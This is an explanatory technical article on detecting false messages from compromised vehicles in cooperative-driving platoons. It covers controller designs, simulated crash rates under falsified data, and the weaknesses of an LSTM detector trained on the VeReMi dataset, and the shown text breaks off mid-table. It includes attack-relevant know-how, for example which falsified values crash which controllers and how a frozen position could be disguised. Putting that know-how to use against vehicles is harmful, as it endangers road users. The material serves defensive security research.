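# Detecting false messages from a compromised vehicle in a platoon with machine-learning classifiers

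## How a platoon depends on its members' messages

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control, following a leader. The short gaps save fuel by cutting air drag and let a road carry more traffic. Engineers have run platoons on test tracks and public roads since the 1990s. In 2012, the European project SARTRE drove three cars behind a lead truck at up to 90 km/h, with gaps of at most 6 m. A car at that speed covers 6 m in about a quarter of a second, far less time than a human driver needs to react and brake.

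The vehicles can hold such gaps because they exchange data by radio. Each one broadcasts its position, speed and acceleration several times a second, and software in the others uses these numbers to set the throttle and brakes. A compromised member is a vehicle that belongs to the platoon and holds valid credentials but broadcasts wrong numbers, either because someone has tampered with it or because a sensor has failed. A misbehaviour detector is software that judges whether the content of correctly signed messages is true. Many recent detectors are machine-learning classifiers that developers train on examples of genuine and false messages to label new messages, individually or in groups. A missed false message can lead to a collision, and a false alarm can break up a platoon that was driving safely.

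### Radar, radio and the gap

Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which many ordinary cars have, uses only the vehicle's own sensors. A radar measures the distance to the vehicle in front and the difference in speed, and the car adjusts its speed to match. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio messages from other vehicles.

The messages matter because radar does not measure acceleration. When the vehicle in front brakes, an ACC system has to infer this from several distance readings, so it reacts later and must keep a larger gap. In a line of ACC vehicles, the delays can also add up, so that light braking at the front becomes hard braking at the back. Engineers call a line "string stable" if such disturbances shrink toward the back. A CACC vehicle receives the acceleration of the vehicle in front in a message, and it can also receive data from the leader, several vehicles ahead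 and out of its radar's view.

Engineers often express the gap as a time headway, the time a vehicle needs to cover the gap to the vehicle in front at its current speed. In *Attack Impact and Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Platoons*, Kalogiannis, Khodaei and colleagues (2022) used a headway of 0.5 s for one of the CACC systems in their simulations and 2 s for vehicles that fall back on ACC. At 100 km/h, these headways correspond to gaps of about 14 m and 56 m. A platoon that stops relying on its messages therefore has to widen each gap by about 42 m, and in a line of six vehicles the last one has to drop back by more than 200 m relative to the leader. While the gaps are widening, the vehicles are still too close together for ACC.

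The cooperative awareness message (CAM), here called the awareness message, carries the data. Its American counterpart is the basic safety message. According to *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016), the core contents of an awareness message are position, heading, speed, steering-wheel angle and vehicle size, and most CACC proposals add acceleration. The radio reaches 100 to 500 m, depending on the surroundings. Each vehicle in a platoon usually sends ten awareness messages a second, so at 100 km/h it moves 2.8 m between messages.

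### What four common controllers use

The controller is the software that turns measurements and messages into a command to accelerate or brake. PATH, Ploeg, Consensus and Flatbed are four designs that recur in research on platoon security. They differ in which data they receive by radio and from which vehicles. The comparison below follows Kalogiannis and colleagues, with ACC added for reference. "Predecessor" means the vehicle directly in front.

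| Controller | Gap in the simulations | From own radar | From the predecessor's messages | From the leader's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 2 s | distance, speed | nothing | nothing |
| PATH | 5 m at any speed | distance, speed | speed, acceleration | speed, acceleration |
| Ploeg | 0.5 s | distance, speed | acceleration | nothing |
| Consensus | 0.8 s | distance | nothing | position, speed |
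| Flatbed | 5 m at any speed | distance, speed | speed | speed |

The PATH and Flatbed controllers can take the predecessor's speed from either radar or radio. Flatbed gets its name from an imaginary tow truck that carries the whole platoon, and each vehicle compares its own speed with the truck's. The Consensus controller sets the spacing between vehicles by combining a fixed distance with a headway.

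The table gives a rough idea of which false values can disturb each platoon. A compromised vehicle in the middle of a Consensus platoon has no direct influence on steady driving, because the other vehicles use only the leader's messages. If the leader is compromised, every follower receives its false position at once. The only transmitted value that Ploeg uses is the predecessor's acceleration, so a false message directly affects one vehicle, and the others are affected through that vehicle's movements. PATH receives four values by radio, and two senders can give it false speeds and accelerations. In simulations, some of these false values cause crashes.

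All four controllers use radar to measure the distance to the predecessor, but they combine this reading with values received by radio, so a large enough false acceleration can outweigh a correct distance until the gap has already shrunk. The radar is more useful as an independent check on the messages. Kalogiannis and colleagues assumed an error of 0.1 m for radar distance and 1 m for the position in a message, so a follower knows fairly precisely where its predecessor is. It can check the leader's position this way only if it drives directly behind the leader.

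### Why valid signatures do not settle the matter

An authority issues each vehicle a secret key and a certificate. The vehicle digitally signs every awareness message with the key and attaches the certificate, so receivers can immediately check that the message comes from an authorised vehicle and that nobody has altered it on the way. An attacker who has only bought a radio therefore cannot pass as an authorised vehicle. A time stamp inside the message also gives some protection against someone who records a message and retransmits it later.

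The signature on a message identifies the sender but does not show that the data are correct. Manufacturers can store the secret key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant chip that signs messages without releasing the key, but as van der Heijden and colleagues point out in their survey, the chip cannot check whether the data it signs are correct. An attacker can change the software that composes the messages, insert false readings into the vehicle's internal network, or interfere with a sensor. Each of these attacks produces a false position with a valid signature. Kalogiannis, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Attention in Motion*, assume such an attacker, who cannot extract keys but uses malware to alter the data before the vehicle transmits them.

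Cryptography still limits what an attacker can do. *AttentionGuard* (Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker that can falsify its own position, speed and acceleration but cannot pose as another vehicle. A detector can therefore collect one sender's messages and examine them as a series. However, the series can break off when a vehicle changes its certificate, which vehicles do from time to time to protect their owners' privacy.

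A broken sensor produces the same kind of false message as an attacker. *Physics Joins AI* (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues) names drifting satellite positioning and radar malfunction as ordinary causes of false data. *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) can separate malfunctions from attacks because the researchers programmed both into the dataset, but a receiving vehicle has only the numbers in the message. If the position in a message is 10 m off, the follower brakes or accelerates wrongly whatever the reason, so "misbehaviour" in this field covers both. The cause does affect how hard detection is, because sensor faults occur at random moments and serve no purpose, whereas an attacker can wait until the platoon is most vulnerable and choose values that look plausible.

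### The kinds of false message

The table defines the false messages that appear in the studies of platoon detectors. In the invented example, a compromised member drives at a steady 25 m/s and sends ten messages a second, so three successive messages should give its position along the road as 100.0, 102.5 and 105.0 m.

| Kind | What the compromised member sends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position | the same coordinates every time | 100.0, 100.0, 100.0 m |
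| Random position | new random coordinates in each message | 3,410, 87, 1,962 m |
| Constant offset | the true value plus a fixed error | 110.0, 112.5, 115.0 m |
| Random offset | the true value plus a new random error each time | 107.0, 98.5, 106.0 m |
| Eventual stop | true data at first, then a frozen position and zero speed | 100.0, 102.5, 102.5 m; speed 25, 0, 0 m/s |
| Random speed | a true position with a new random speed each time | speed 4, 31, 17 m/s |
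| Replay from one neighbour | data it received earlier from one particular vehicle | 80.0, 82.5, 85.0 m |
| Replay from random neighbours | data it received earlier from a different vehicle each time | 80.0, 41.5, 118.0 m |
| Gradual drift | the true value plus an error that grows step by step | 100.5, 103.5, 106.5 m |
| Combined falsification | false position, speed and acceleration that agree with one another | 100.0, 102.49, 104.96 m; speed 25.0, 24.8, 24.6 m/s; acceleration −2 m/s² |

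Most of these come from VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated vehicle messages that van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) created for comparing detectors, and from its later extension. Franceschini, Ghiro and Lo Cigno, in *An On-Line Misbehavior Detection Framework for Vehicular Networks*, describe both forms of replay, which the dataset lists as "data replay" and "disruptive". In both, the sender puts old data from elsewhere into its own new message, with a fresh signature and time stamp, so the usual protection against replay does not apply. Offsets can affect speed or acceleration as well as position.

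*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) still uses these definitions. It tests its detector on constant position, constant offset, random position and random speed, together with messages whose values are correct but late. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor dataset that adds six new kinds of misbehavior. One is feigned braking, in which a vehicle sends a false acceleration value of the sort that a Ploeg or PATH platoon would act on.

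Some false position reports can be detected from two consecutive messages. A vehicle travelling at 25 m/s cannot stay at 100.0 m, and it cannot move 3 km in the tenth of a second between messages. The 2018 VeReMi paper compares random positions to the output of a broken GPS receiver and finds them quite easy to detect. A constant offset from the true position is harder to detect, because the reported position still advances by 2.5 m per message, which matches the reported speed. It can only be detected by comparing the reported position with something outside that sender's messages, such as a radar reading.

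Gradual drift and combined falsification are attacks described in research on platoons. In simulations by Kalogiannis and colleagues, an attacker using combined falsification changes the position, speed or acceleration by a small step in each message, then calculates the other two values to match. The false values stay within 10 m, 10 m/s or 10 m/s² of the true ones, because a larger jump in a tenth of a second would require an impossible speed or acceleration.

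In the table's example, the member sends messages as if it were braking at 2 m/s² while it keeps driving at 25 m/s. After one second, the false position is only 1 m behind the true one, no more than the error those simulations assume for positions reported by honest vehicles. The false speed is 2 m/s too low, a difference that the radar of the vehicle directly behind could easily measure. But if the sender is the leader of a PATH or Flatbed platoon, all the vehicles further back receive the same false speed and cannot detect the leader by radar.

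The size of the false position offsets also differs greatly between studies. The constant offset in the original VeReMi data is 250 m along one axis and 150 m along the other, and its random offsets go up to 300 m. The fixed position errors in the platoon simulations of Kalogiannis and colleagues range from 3 to 11 m. An error of 3 m is dangerous when the gap between vehicles is 5 m, and it is also much closer to ordinary positioning noise than the VeReMi offsets are. A high score on large offsets is therefore weak evidence that a detector will detect small ones, even though both have the same name.

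### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 messages, of which 100 are false. A confusion matrix sets out what happened:

| | Labelled false | Labelled genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false messages | 90 | 10 |
| 900 genuine messages | 30 | 870 |

Recall is the share of false messages that the detector catches, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 90 out of 120, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

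F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

The harmonic mean is low if either value is low, so a detector cannot get a high F1 score by flagging everything.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 960 out of 1,000, or 0.96. It sounds better than the other figures but is less informative, because a detector that never raised an alarm would still reach 0.90 on the same messages. For this reason, Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend precision and recall whenever one class is much larger than the other, as is normal on a road.

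The 30 false alarms amount to one in every 30 genuine messages. A platoon member sends 30 messages in three seconds, so a vehicle that left the platoon at the first alarm would leave almost as soon as it joined.

Many detectors also classify misbehaviour by kind, and the confusion matrix then has a row for each true kind and a column for each label. Authors often convert each row to percentages, which makes the figure on the diagonal the recall for that row's kind. Calculating precision from such a table also requires the number of messages in each row.

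Averaging can hide the same imbalance in published scores. Li and colleagues report a precision of 0.91 and an F1 score of 0.89 for the general version of their platoon detector. Their confusion matrix shows that the detector caught 1,704,274 attack steps, missed 132,989, and raised 829,575 false alarms among about 6.4 million genuine steps. For attacks alone, these counts give a recall of 0.93, an F1 score of 0.78 and a precision of 0.67, which means about one alarm in three was false. The higher published figures match an average over both classes weighted by size, in which genuine steps carry more than three quarters of the weight.

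## Simulated attacks on platoons with no detector

Precision and recall do not measure how much harm a missed false message does. That harm depends on the platoon's controller and which transmitted values it uses. Two groups, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and at the University of Brescia, measured it by counting crashes in simulated platoons that act on every message they receive. With the Ploeg controller, a false position on its own never crashes the platoon in the Stockholm simulations, but a frozen or random position usually does in the Brescia simulations. The results differ because the simulated vehicles learn their distance to the vehicle in front in different ways, which limits how widely the Brescia crash rates apply.

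Both groups used Plexe, a program that adds platoons to the traffic simulator SUMO. SUMO moves the vehicles, a network simulator carries the messages between them, and Plexe passes the received values to the controllers. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017) had already used Plexe to test three kinds of false data, as well as jamming, which blocks the radio. It counted only the first collision in each run because Plexe could not reliably simulate chain collisions. The later studies report the share of runs that end in a crash, so a rate of 80% means that 80% of runs had a crash, regardless of how many vehicles collided.

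### Four controllers and nine kinds of false data

Kalogiannis and colleagues, who also built a detector, ran the broadest set of attacks on platoons without one. Six identical cars drove on a straight road, and the leader gently sped up and slowed down around 50, 80, 100 or 150 km/h. The false messages came from either the leader or the third car. The researchers tested each attack in steady driving, while a seventh car joined in the middle, and while a car left. The parameters they list give nearly 500 settings for each controller, and they ran every setting ten times with different random radio delays.

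The table shows the percentage of these experiments that ended in a crash. Each combined falsification attack is named after the value that the other two follow.

| False data | PATH | Ploeg | Consensus | Flatbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position offset | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Constant false speed | 97 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Constant false acceleration | 63 | 60 | 0 | 8 |
| Gradual position drift | 0 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
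| Gradual speed drift | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gradual acceleration drift | 100 | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| Combined, from position | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Combined, from speed | 100 | 100 | 29 | 54 |
| Combined, from acceleration | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 |

Most of the zeros occur when the controller does not use the false value, such as speed with Ploeg or position with PATH. Combined attacks overcome this protection because the controller always uses at least one of the three false values.

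When Ploeg received a constant false acceleration, the platoon crashed in 60% of the experiments, drove unsteadily in 20%, and stayed stable in 20%. The stable experiments were probably those with a false acceleration of zero, one of the five values tested, because zero is close to the true acceleration when a platoon drives gently. If so, every experiment with a clearly false acceleration ended in a crash or unsteady driving.

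In Eclipse SUMO's *MSCFModel_CC.cpp*, which contains the controllers, a false acceleration can easily outweigh a correct radar distance. With the default settings, PATH multiplies the predecessor's reported acceleration by 0.5 and the error in the gap by 0.04. An error of 1 m/s² in the reported acceleration therefore has as much effect as a gap error of 12.5 m, although the whole gap is only 5 m. The low weight on distance keeps driving smooth when the messages are true. In this code, PATH also takes the predecessor's speed from messages, even though the radar measures it, so a false speed directly affects the calculation.

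Averaged over the nine rows, the crash rate is 73% for PATH, 51% for Ploeg, 38% for Flatbed and 34% for Consensus. These averages weight every row equally, so a different mix of attacks would change the ranking. Against constant position offsets alone, Consensus is by far the worst.

### The odd results for Consensus

Consensus calculates spacing from transmitted positions, so it is expected to be sensitive to false ones, but the 100% crash rate is harder to explain. It includes steady offsets of only 3 m, which ought to shift the gap by a few metres, and the normal gap in these Consensus platoons is about 35 m at 100 km/h. Kalogiannis and colleagues do not explain how such a small offset leads to a crash. In one place they write that all the controllers are resilient to constant and gradual position errors, which contradicts their result tables. Another group should repeat this test before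 anyone relies on the figure.

The tables also record crashes when the third car, not the leader, sent the false position. That should not happen if Consensus uses only the leader's messages, as the researchers' list of controller inputs indicates. A possible explanation is in the Eclipse SUMO code, where a Consensus vehicle calculates its acceleration by going through all the other vehicles in the platoon and using a table of weights to determine which of them count. A vehicle in the middle can therefore influence those behind it if the weights include it. According to a comment in the same code, the controller works only when the vehicles travel from west to east on a straight road, because it uses raw map coordinates. The Consensus results come from a simplified version of a controller that would need more work before it could drive on a real road.

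### Joins and exits

Flatbed does not use acceleration, but constant false accelerations still caused Flatbed platoons to crash in 8% of the experiments, always during joins. A joining car first drives alongside the platoon under a different controller, which evidently does react to acceleration, and switches to Flatbed only when it moves into the gap. In one example from Kalogiannis and colleagues, the car ahead of the gap falsely reported hard braking. The vehicle that reacted to the report was still slowing down after it had switched to Flatbed, and a collision followed. A platoon can therefore be vulnerable to false data that its main controller does not use.

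Joins also give false positions another way to affect a platoon. While the joining car waits in the next lane, its radar points at an empty lane or other traffic, so it calculates its place from the transmitted position of the car it will follow. This may be why constant position offsets made 8% of the Flatbed experiments unsteady, although Flatbed itself does not use position.

The manoeuvre also affects which cars collide. When the leader of a Flatbed platoon at 100 km/h sent a combined false speed during steady driving, the second car ran into the leader. During a join, the same attack made the joining car hit the car in front as it entered the platoon. During an exit, the collision happened further back.

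### How severe the crashes were

The speed difference between two cars at impact roughly measures a crash's severity. In steady driving, a leader that sent combined false positions caused crashes at differences of 50 to 65 km/h across all four controllers. During joins, the same kind of attack caused crashes at differences of about 18 to 58 km/h. Some crashes were much milder. In one, during an exit with the Flatbed controller, the difference was less than 5 km/h.

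Crashes under the Consensus controller tended to be less severe at higher speeds. Its gaps grow with speed, which gives the vehicles more room to correct. PATH and Flatbed keep fixed gaps, so their vehicles do not get this extra room.

The time until impact matters as much to detector design as the force of the impact. In one of the PATH simulations, a follower that gradually falsified its speed caused a crash in less than 6 s, at a speed difference of 27 km/h. A detector would have to raise the alarm well before then to give the vehicles time to widen their gaps.

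An attack can also remove a platoon's benefits without causing a collision. When the leader of a Consensus platoon travelling at 100 km/h reported a speed well below its real one, the gaps between cars grew from 35 m to 230 m. At that distance, the cars save no fuel and take up more road than ordinary traffic.

Kalogiannis and colleagues also jammed all messages to one vehicle while another member sent a drifting position. The jamming led to crashes under PATH and Flatbed but not under Consensus or Ploeg. Both Consensus and Ploeg have a planned response to missing messages, which seems to have helped. Consensus widens its gaps when no message arrives for 100 ms, and Ploeg estimates the predecessor's acceleration from radar readings.

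These percentages are useful for showing which controllers are sensitive to which false values, but they are not probabilities of crashing on a real road. The researchers chose demanding moments to start the attacks, all the cars had the same engines and brakes, and the share of crashes depends on which false values they included.

### The Brescia simulations

Franceschini and colleagues tested only the Ploeg controller, but with longer platoons and other kinds of false message. They simulated platoons of 4, 8 and 16 vehicles on a three-lane motorway, with a headway of 0.5 s. The leader's speed varied by 5 km/h around 100 km/h in a ten-second cycle. Between 15 and 30 s into each run, one vehicle in the platoon began to send false data. In the platoons of 4 and 8, the sender could be any vehicle except the last, whose messages no Ploeg vehicle uses. In the platoons of 16, it was either the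 leader or the eighth vehicle. They ran 100 repetitions for each combination of sender and one of eight kinds of misbehaviour, for a total of 9,600 runs without a defence.

Ghiro and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the test with platoons of four vehicles, once alone on the road and once with nine other vehicles around them. The surrounding traffic made no visible difference.

| Misbehaviour | Crashes, Franceschini and colleagues | Crashes, Ghiro and colleagues |
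|---|---|---|
| Constant position | about 80% | 100% |
| Random position | about 80% | 100% |
| Eventual stop | about 80% | 100% |
| Replay from one neighbour | about 63% | some runs |
| Replay from random neighbours | about 63% | some runs |
| Random position offset | 0% | 0% |
| Random speed | 0% | 0% |
| Random speed offset | 0% | 0% |

Ghiro and colleagues do not say why the first three rates rose from 80% to 100%. The platoons were shorter on average, but under Ploeg a false message directly affects only the next vehicle, so length should not matter much.

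Franceschini and colleagues state an overall crash rate of 58%, which does not follow from their rates for the separate kinds. Each kind had the same number of runs, so the overall rate should be the plain average:

(3 × 80% + 2 × 63% + 3 × 0%) / 8 ≈ 46%

Part of the gap may come from an error in the text, which lists random position offsets both among the harmless attacks and among those that cause crashes in 80% of runs. The second mention should almost certainly be eventual stop, as it is in the later paper. Counting random offsets at 80% as well would raise the average to 56%, which is close to the stated figure but doesn't match it. The 46% average is the better summary, although it also depends on the choice of the eight kinds of attack, three of which never cause a crash.

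### Why false positions crash Ploeg in one simulation only

In the Stockholm runs, every Ploeg platoon stayed stable under constant and drifting position errors. In the Brescia runs, a frozen position crashed most or all of the Ploeg platoons. The Ploeg controller in SUMO does not read transmitted positions, so the size of the error cannot explain the difference, even though a frozen position soon produces a much larger error than an offset of a few metres.

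Its formula in Eclipse SUMO, with the default settings filled in, is:

change in u per second = [ −u + 0.2 × (d − 2 − 0.5v) + 0.7 × (v_front − v − 0.5a) + a_front ] / 0.5

Here u is the acceleration that the controller requests, d is the distance to the vehicle in front, v and a are the vehicle's own speed and acceleration, and v_front and a_front are those of the vehicle in front. The term with d pulls the vehicle towards a gap of 2 m plus half a second's travel, which is about 16 m at 100 km/h. The simulator supplies d and v_front in place of a radar, and only a_front comes from a message, so a false position does not enter the formula. An error of 1 m/s² in a_front changes u as much as an error of 5 m in the gap, which is consistent with the many crashes that false accelerations caused in Stockholm.

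The Brescia vehicles must therefore have calculated the distance d from the positions in the messages. Both Brescia papers include a diagram of what a vehicle does after an alarm, and "Use Radar" is one of the steps, so the vehicles relied on transmitted positions until then. Ghiro and colleagues attribute the 100% crash rate to Ploeg's strong dependence on the distance to the preceding vehicle. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because a false message can exploit that dependence only if the distance comes from messages.

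The pattern of crashes supports this reading. A follower at 100 km/h covers a 15 m gap in about half a second, so its calculated distance to the car ahead falls to zero half a second after that car's reported position freezes. A random position can make the car ahead appear to be kilometres away or behind the follower. Random offsets, by contrast, fall on both sides of the true position and largely cancel out over several messages. Random speeds have no effect, as one would expect if the vehicles still measured speed with their own sensors.

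An ordinary Ploeg platoon would probably survive most of the eight kinds. Under eventual stop, the false message also reports an acceleration of zero. The Brescia leader's true acceleration never exceeds about 0.9 m/s², so the car behind it receives a value that is wrong by at most that much, which is equivalent to a gap error of 4 or 5 m in a gap of 16 m. Replayed accelerations from other members of the same gently driving platoon should also be fairly close to the truth. The crashes under replay, like those under frozen positions, therefore probably depend on the false positions. Nobody has tested this in print by repeating the Brescia runs with the distance taken from radar throughout.

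The two sets of results are compatible because the Brescia version of Ploeg calculates spacing from messages rather than radar. False positions are dangerous to any vehicle that does this, including those using Consensus, and could also be dangerous to a platoon whose radar has failed. The rates of 80% and 100% therefore do not describe Ploeg platoons in general, and any benefit that a detector shows in the Brescia simulation is measured against an unusually vulnerable baseline. The eight kinds also leave out a false acceleration sent on its own, the only single false value that crashed Ploeg in the Stockholm runs.

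## A neural network tested on recorded messages

Franceschini and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the same eight kinds of misbehaviour that appear in the Brescia simulations. The detector is a small neural network, a program with many numerical settings that a computer adjusts until the outputs match labelled examples. The group first tested it offline, on stored messages from an earlier simulation, with no vehicle reacting to the result. It labelled 95.22% of the message groups correctly. However, it sometimes labels data copied from another vehicle as genuine, and it cannot detect a constant position offset because preparing the data for the network removes the offset.

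### The VeReMi data

Before VeReMi, researchers mostly tested detectors on their own simulations, which made the results hard to compare. The original dataset by van der Heijden and colleagues contains five kinds of false position. Kamel and colleagues extended it with more kinds of misbehaviour, more data and realistic sensor errors.

The messages come from simulated traffic in a 1.61 km² part of Luxembourg City. Traffic peaks at 67.4 vehicles per km², or about 110 vehicles at once, according to the master's thesis behind the detector, *A neural-network based anomaly detection system and a safety protocol* (Franceschini, 2024). Each vehicle sends one message a second, a tenth of the usual rate in a platoon. In the extension, 30% of the vehicles misbehave, and each kind of misbehaviour has its own folder. For the kinds used here, a vehicle misbehaves either for the whole run or not at all.

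The files do not mark which messages are false. Each vehicle has a log of the messages it received, and a separate "ground truth" file holds the values the senders should have sent. Franceschini's program matched the two by message number. If any value differed, the program gave the message the label of its folder, such as "random speed". Otherwise, it labeled the message genuine. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) describes the same procedure. This procedure ignores the size of the error, so a position wrong by 20 cm gets the same label as one wrong by 200 m.

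### From five messages to 24 numbers

The detector groups messages by sender and receiver and cuts each series into non-overlapping windows of five messages. If each vehicle sends ten messages a second, a receiving vehicle gets a label for each sender every half second. A longer window would give the network more data but delay the alarm.

A network trained on raw positions could learn the map of Luxembourg and fail everywhere else. The program therefore subtracts the first message in each window from the other four and gives the network only the differences. The table shows this for a car that starts at 10 m/s, accelerates at 1 m/s² and sends one message a second. Its position after t seconds is 200 + 10t + t²/2 metres.

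| Time | Position | Speed | Acceleration | Position difference | Speed difference | Acceleration difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 200.0 m | 10 m/s | 1 m/s² | – | – | – |
| 1 s | 210.5 m | 11 m/s | 1 m/s² | 10.5 m | 1 m/s | 0 |
| 2 s | 222.0 m | 12 m/s | 1 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2 m/s | 0 |
| 3 s | 234.5 m | 13 m/s | 1 m/s² | 34.5 m | 3 m/s | 0 |
| 4 s | 248.0 m | 14 m/s | 1 m/s² | 48.0 m | 4 m/s | 0 |

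Franceschini and colleagues give a similar example for a car that starts at 1 m/s. Their table shows the positions as negative and the acceleration difference as 1, but both must be errors, because the car moves forwards and its acceleration does not change.

The network receives the time difference and the last three columns. Position and speed each have an x and a y part, so a window has four rows of six numbers. The time difference matters when a message gets lost, because the next row then covers two seconds instead of one.

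The differences still allow a physical check. In the table, the car covers 10.5, 11.5, 12.5 and 13.5 m in successive seconds. The distance grows by 1 m each time, which agrees with a speed that rises by 1 m/s each second. But the rows no longer contain the speed itself, so a car that followed the same path but reported 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 m/s would produce the same rows.

Each window takes the label of its last message. This choice makes little difference in VeReMi, because a window's five messages come from one vehicle and normally have the same label. It would matter on the road, where a window can begin with genuine messages and end with false ones, but the network had no such windows to learn from.

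Genuine messages greatly outnumber those of any single kind of misbehaviour. In one ready-labelled version of the data from Kamel and colleagues, they make up 59.5% of about 3.2 million messages. A network trained on such data could score well by choosing "genuine" whenever the evidence was unclear. Franceschini and colleagues therefore used the same number of windows for each of the eight kinds of misbehaviour, and twice that number of genuine windows to discourage false alarms.

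### The network

The first layer is an LSTM, short for "long short-term memory". It processes the four rows in order and carries information from each row to the next. Each of its 256 units stores a number C, which it updates at every row:

C_new = f × C_old + i × c

Here c is a new value between −1 and 1, calculated from the current row and the layer's previous outputs. The factors f and i, called gates, lie between 0 and 1. The first sets how much of the old number the unit keeps, and the second sets how much of the new value it adds. A third gate, o, controls the unit's output h:

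h = o × tanh(C_new)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The gates are themselves the results of calculations, for example:

f = σ(W × [h_old, x] + b)

In this formula, x is the current row, h_old is the list of outputs after the previous row, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Each gate has its own W and b, which training adjusts. The gates let a unit build up a value over several rows, for example when the position stays the same from row to row.

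The outputs after the fourth row go to an ordinary layer of 156 units, which feeds nine final outputs, one for "genuine" and one for each kind of misbehaviour. The nine outputs add up to 1, and the largest determines the label. This design gives the network about 311,000 adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. LSTMs are known for handling long sequences, but a sequence of four rows makes little use of that ability.

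### Offline results

Franceschini and colleagues set aside part of the balanced data to measure accuracy. The table condenses their confusion matrix, with each figure given as a percentage of the windows in the true class.

| True kind | Right label | Most common wrong label | Passed as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 98.9 | eventual stop, 0.5 | – |
| Constant position | 84.2 | eventual stop, 15.3 | 0.4 |
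| Random position | 99.7 | replay from random neighbours, 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Random position offset | 99.0 | genuine, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random speed | 95.2 | random speed offset, 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Random speed offset | 96.8 | random speed, 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Eventual stop | 98.9 | genuine, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Replay from random neighbours | 94.7 | replay from one neighbour, 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Replay from one neighbour | 86.4 | genuine, 6.0 | 6.0 |

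Genuine windows make up a fifth of the balanced data, and each kind of misbehaviour makes up a tenth. Weighting the "right label" column by these shares gives 95.3%, which matches the published 95.22% to within rounding. A different mix of windows would give a different overall score.

Most of the errors confuse one kind of misbehaviour with another, which does no harm if a vehicle responds to every alarm in the same way. The network classifies an average of only 1.0% of false windows as genuine across the eight kinds, and replay from one neighbour accounts for three quarters of these misses.

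The network looks worse on false alarms, since it labels 1.1% of genuine windows as misbehaviour. If one window in 1,000 were false on a real road, the network would catch 99 of the 100 false windows in every 100,000, but it would also flag about 1,100 genuine ones, so about eleven in twelve alarms would be false. At two windows a second, a follower would get a false alarm about its predecessor about every 45 seconds. The same network raised no false alarms in the group's platoon simulations, so the offline rate was far too pessimistic for that kind of driving.

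The subtraction causes the confusion between constant position and eventual stop. A car that drives at a steady 15 m/s and reports a frozen position sends the same position and speed five times, so every difference except time is zero. A car that reports a frozen position and zero speed produces the same zeros. The two windows are identical, so no network could distinguish them.

A genuine car waiting at a red light should produce almost the same window, yet the network rarely confuses it with an eventual stop. The simulated sensor errors may explain this, because they probably make a waiting car's reported position vary slightly, while a frozen position repeats exactly. If the network relies on this difference, an attacker could add a few centimetres of random error to a frozen position and look like a waiting car. *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems*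 found similar shortcuts in detectors for a car's internal data network. Models trained on simple, easily distinguished attacks learned statistical quirks of the dataset, and their high scores did not show that they would work in practice.

The way the researchers divided the data also made the test easier. The code in the thesis shuffles all the windows before splitting them, so the network can be trained on one window from a car and tested on the next window from the same car. Franceschini also notes that the runs for different kinds of misbehaviour repeat the same simulation, so similar drives can appear in both the training and test data. The program also kept the version of the network that scored best on the test windows. All three problems tend to raise the score, by an unknown amount. A fairer test would use streets and vehicles that were not in the training data.

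### Why replay is hard to detect

When a compromised vehicle replays one neighbour's messages, the data are false only because they describe a different vehicle. They come from a real drive, or in VeReMi a simulated one that obeys the same laws of motion, so the speed agrees with the change in position and the acceleration agrees with the change in speed. Checking the messages against the laws of motion therefore reveals nothing wrong.

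Subtracting the first message removes the most useful clue, the wrong reported position. For example, a platoon member that should report 100.0, 102.5 and 105.0 m might instead copy 80.0, 82.5 and 85.0 m from the car behind. Either way, the differences from the first message are 2.5 and 5.0 m. In city traffic, the copied vehicle may be turning or braking while the sender drives straight on, but the window still matches a genuine one from the copied vehicle.

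This network therefore could not detect a perfect copy, yet it labels 86.4% of these windows correctly, so the replayed messages in VeReMi must contain some irregularity that it detects. For instance, the sender may skip or repeat messages, or switch to a different neighbour when the first drives out of range. An attacker who copied messages in order and at their original rate would avoid such irregularities, and the network's accuracy could then be much lower than 86.4%.

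Replay from random neighbours is easier to detect because each message can come from a different car, which makes the reported position jump between cars. In the test, the network classified almost none of these windows as genuine.

A vehicle needs information from outside the window to detect a clean replay. It could check whether two senders report the same track a few seconds apart, or compare the reported position with its radar data. The network receives messages from one sender at a time and no radar data, so it cannot make either check.

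### Why a constant offset disappears

Suppose a vehicle adds the same error c to every position it reports. If p₀ is its true position at the first message and pₖ its true position at a later one, the difference that the network receives is:

(pₖ + c) − (p₀ + c) = pₖ − p₀

The error cancels exactly, whatever its size. In the earlier example, a car that reported 300.0, 310.5, 322.0, 334.5 and 348.0 m would produce the same rows as the honest car, although every position was wrong by 100 m. The network would therefore give both cars the same label, and more training data or a larger network would not help.

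The eight trained labels do not include this attack, so the published scores do not reflect the problem. *FedSecureFormer* (Sathyan, Hari and colleagues, 2025) lists all 19 kinds in the VeReMi extension, including this one. The table compares the two lists. "Flooding" means sending too many messages, and in a Sybil attack a single vehicle pretends to be several.

| Group | Trained labels | In VeReMi but not trained |
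|---|---|---|
| Position | constant, random, random offset | constant offset |
| Speed | random, random offset | constant, constant offset |
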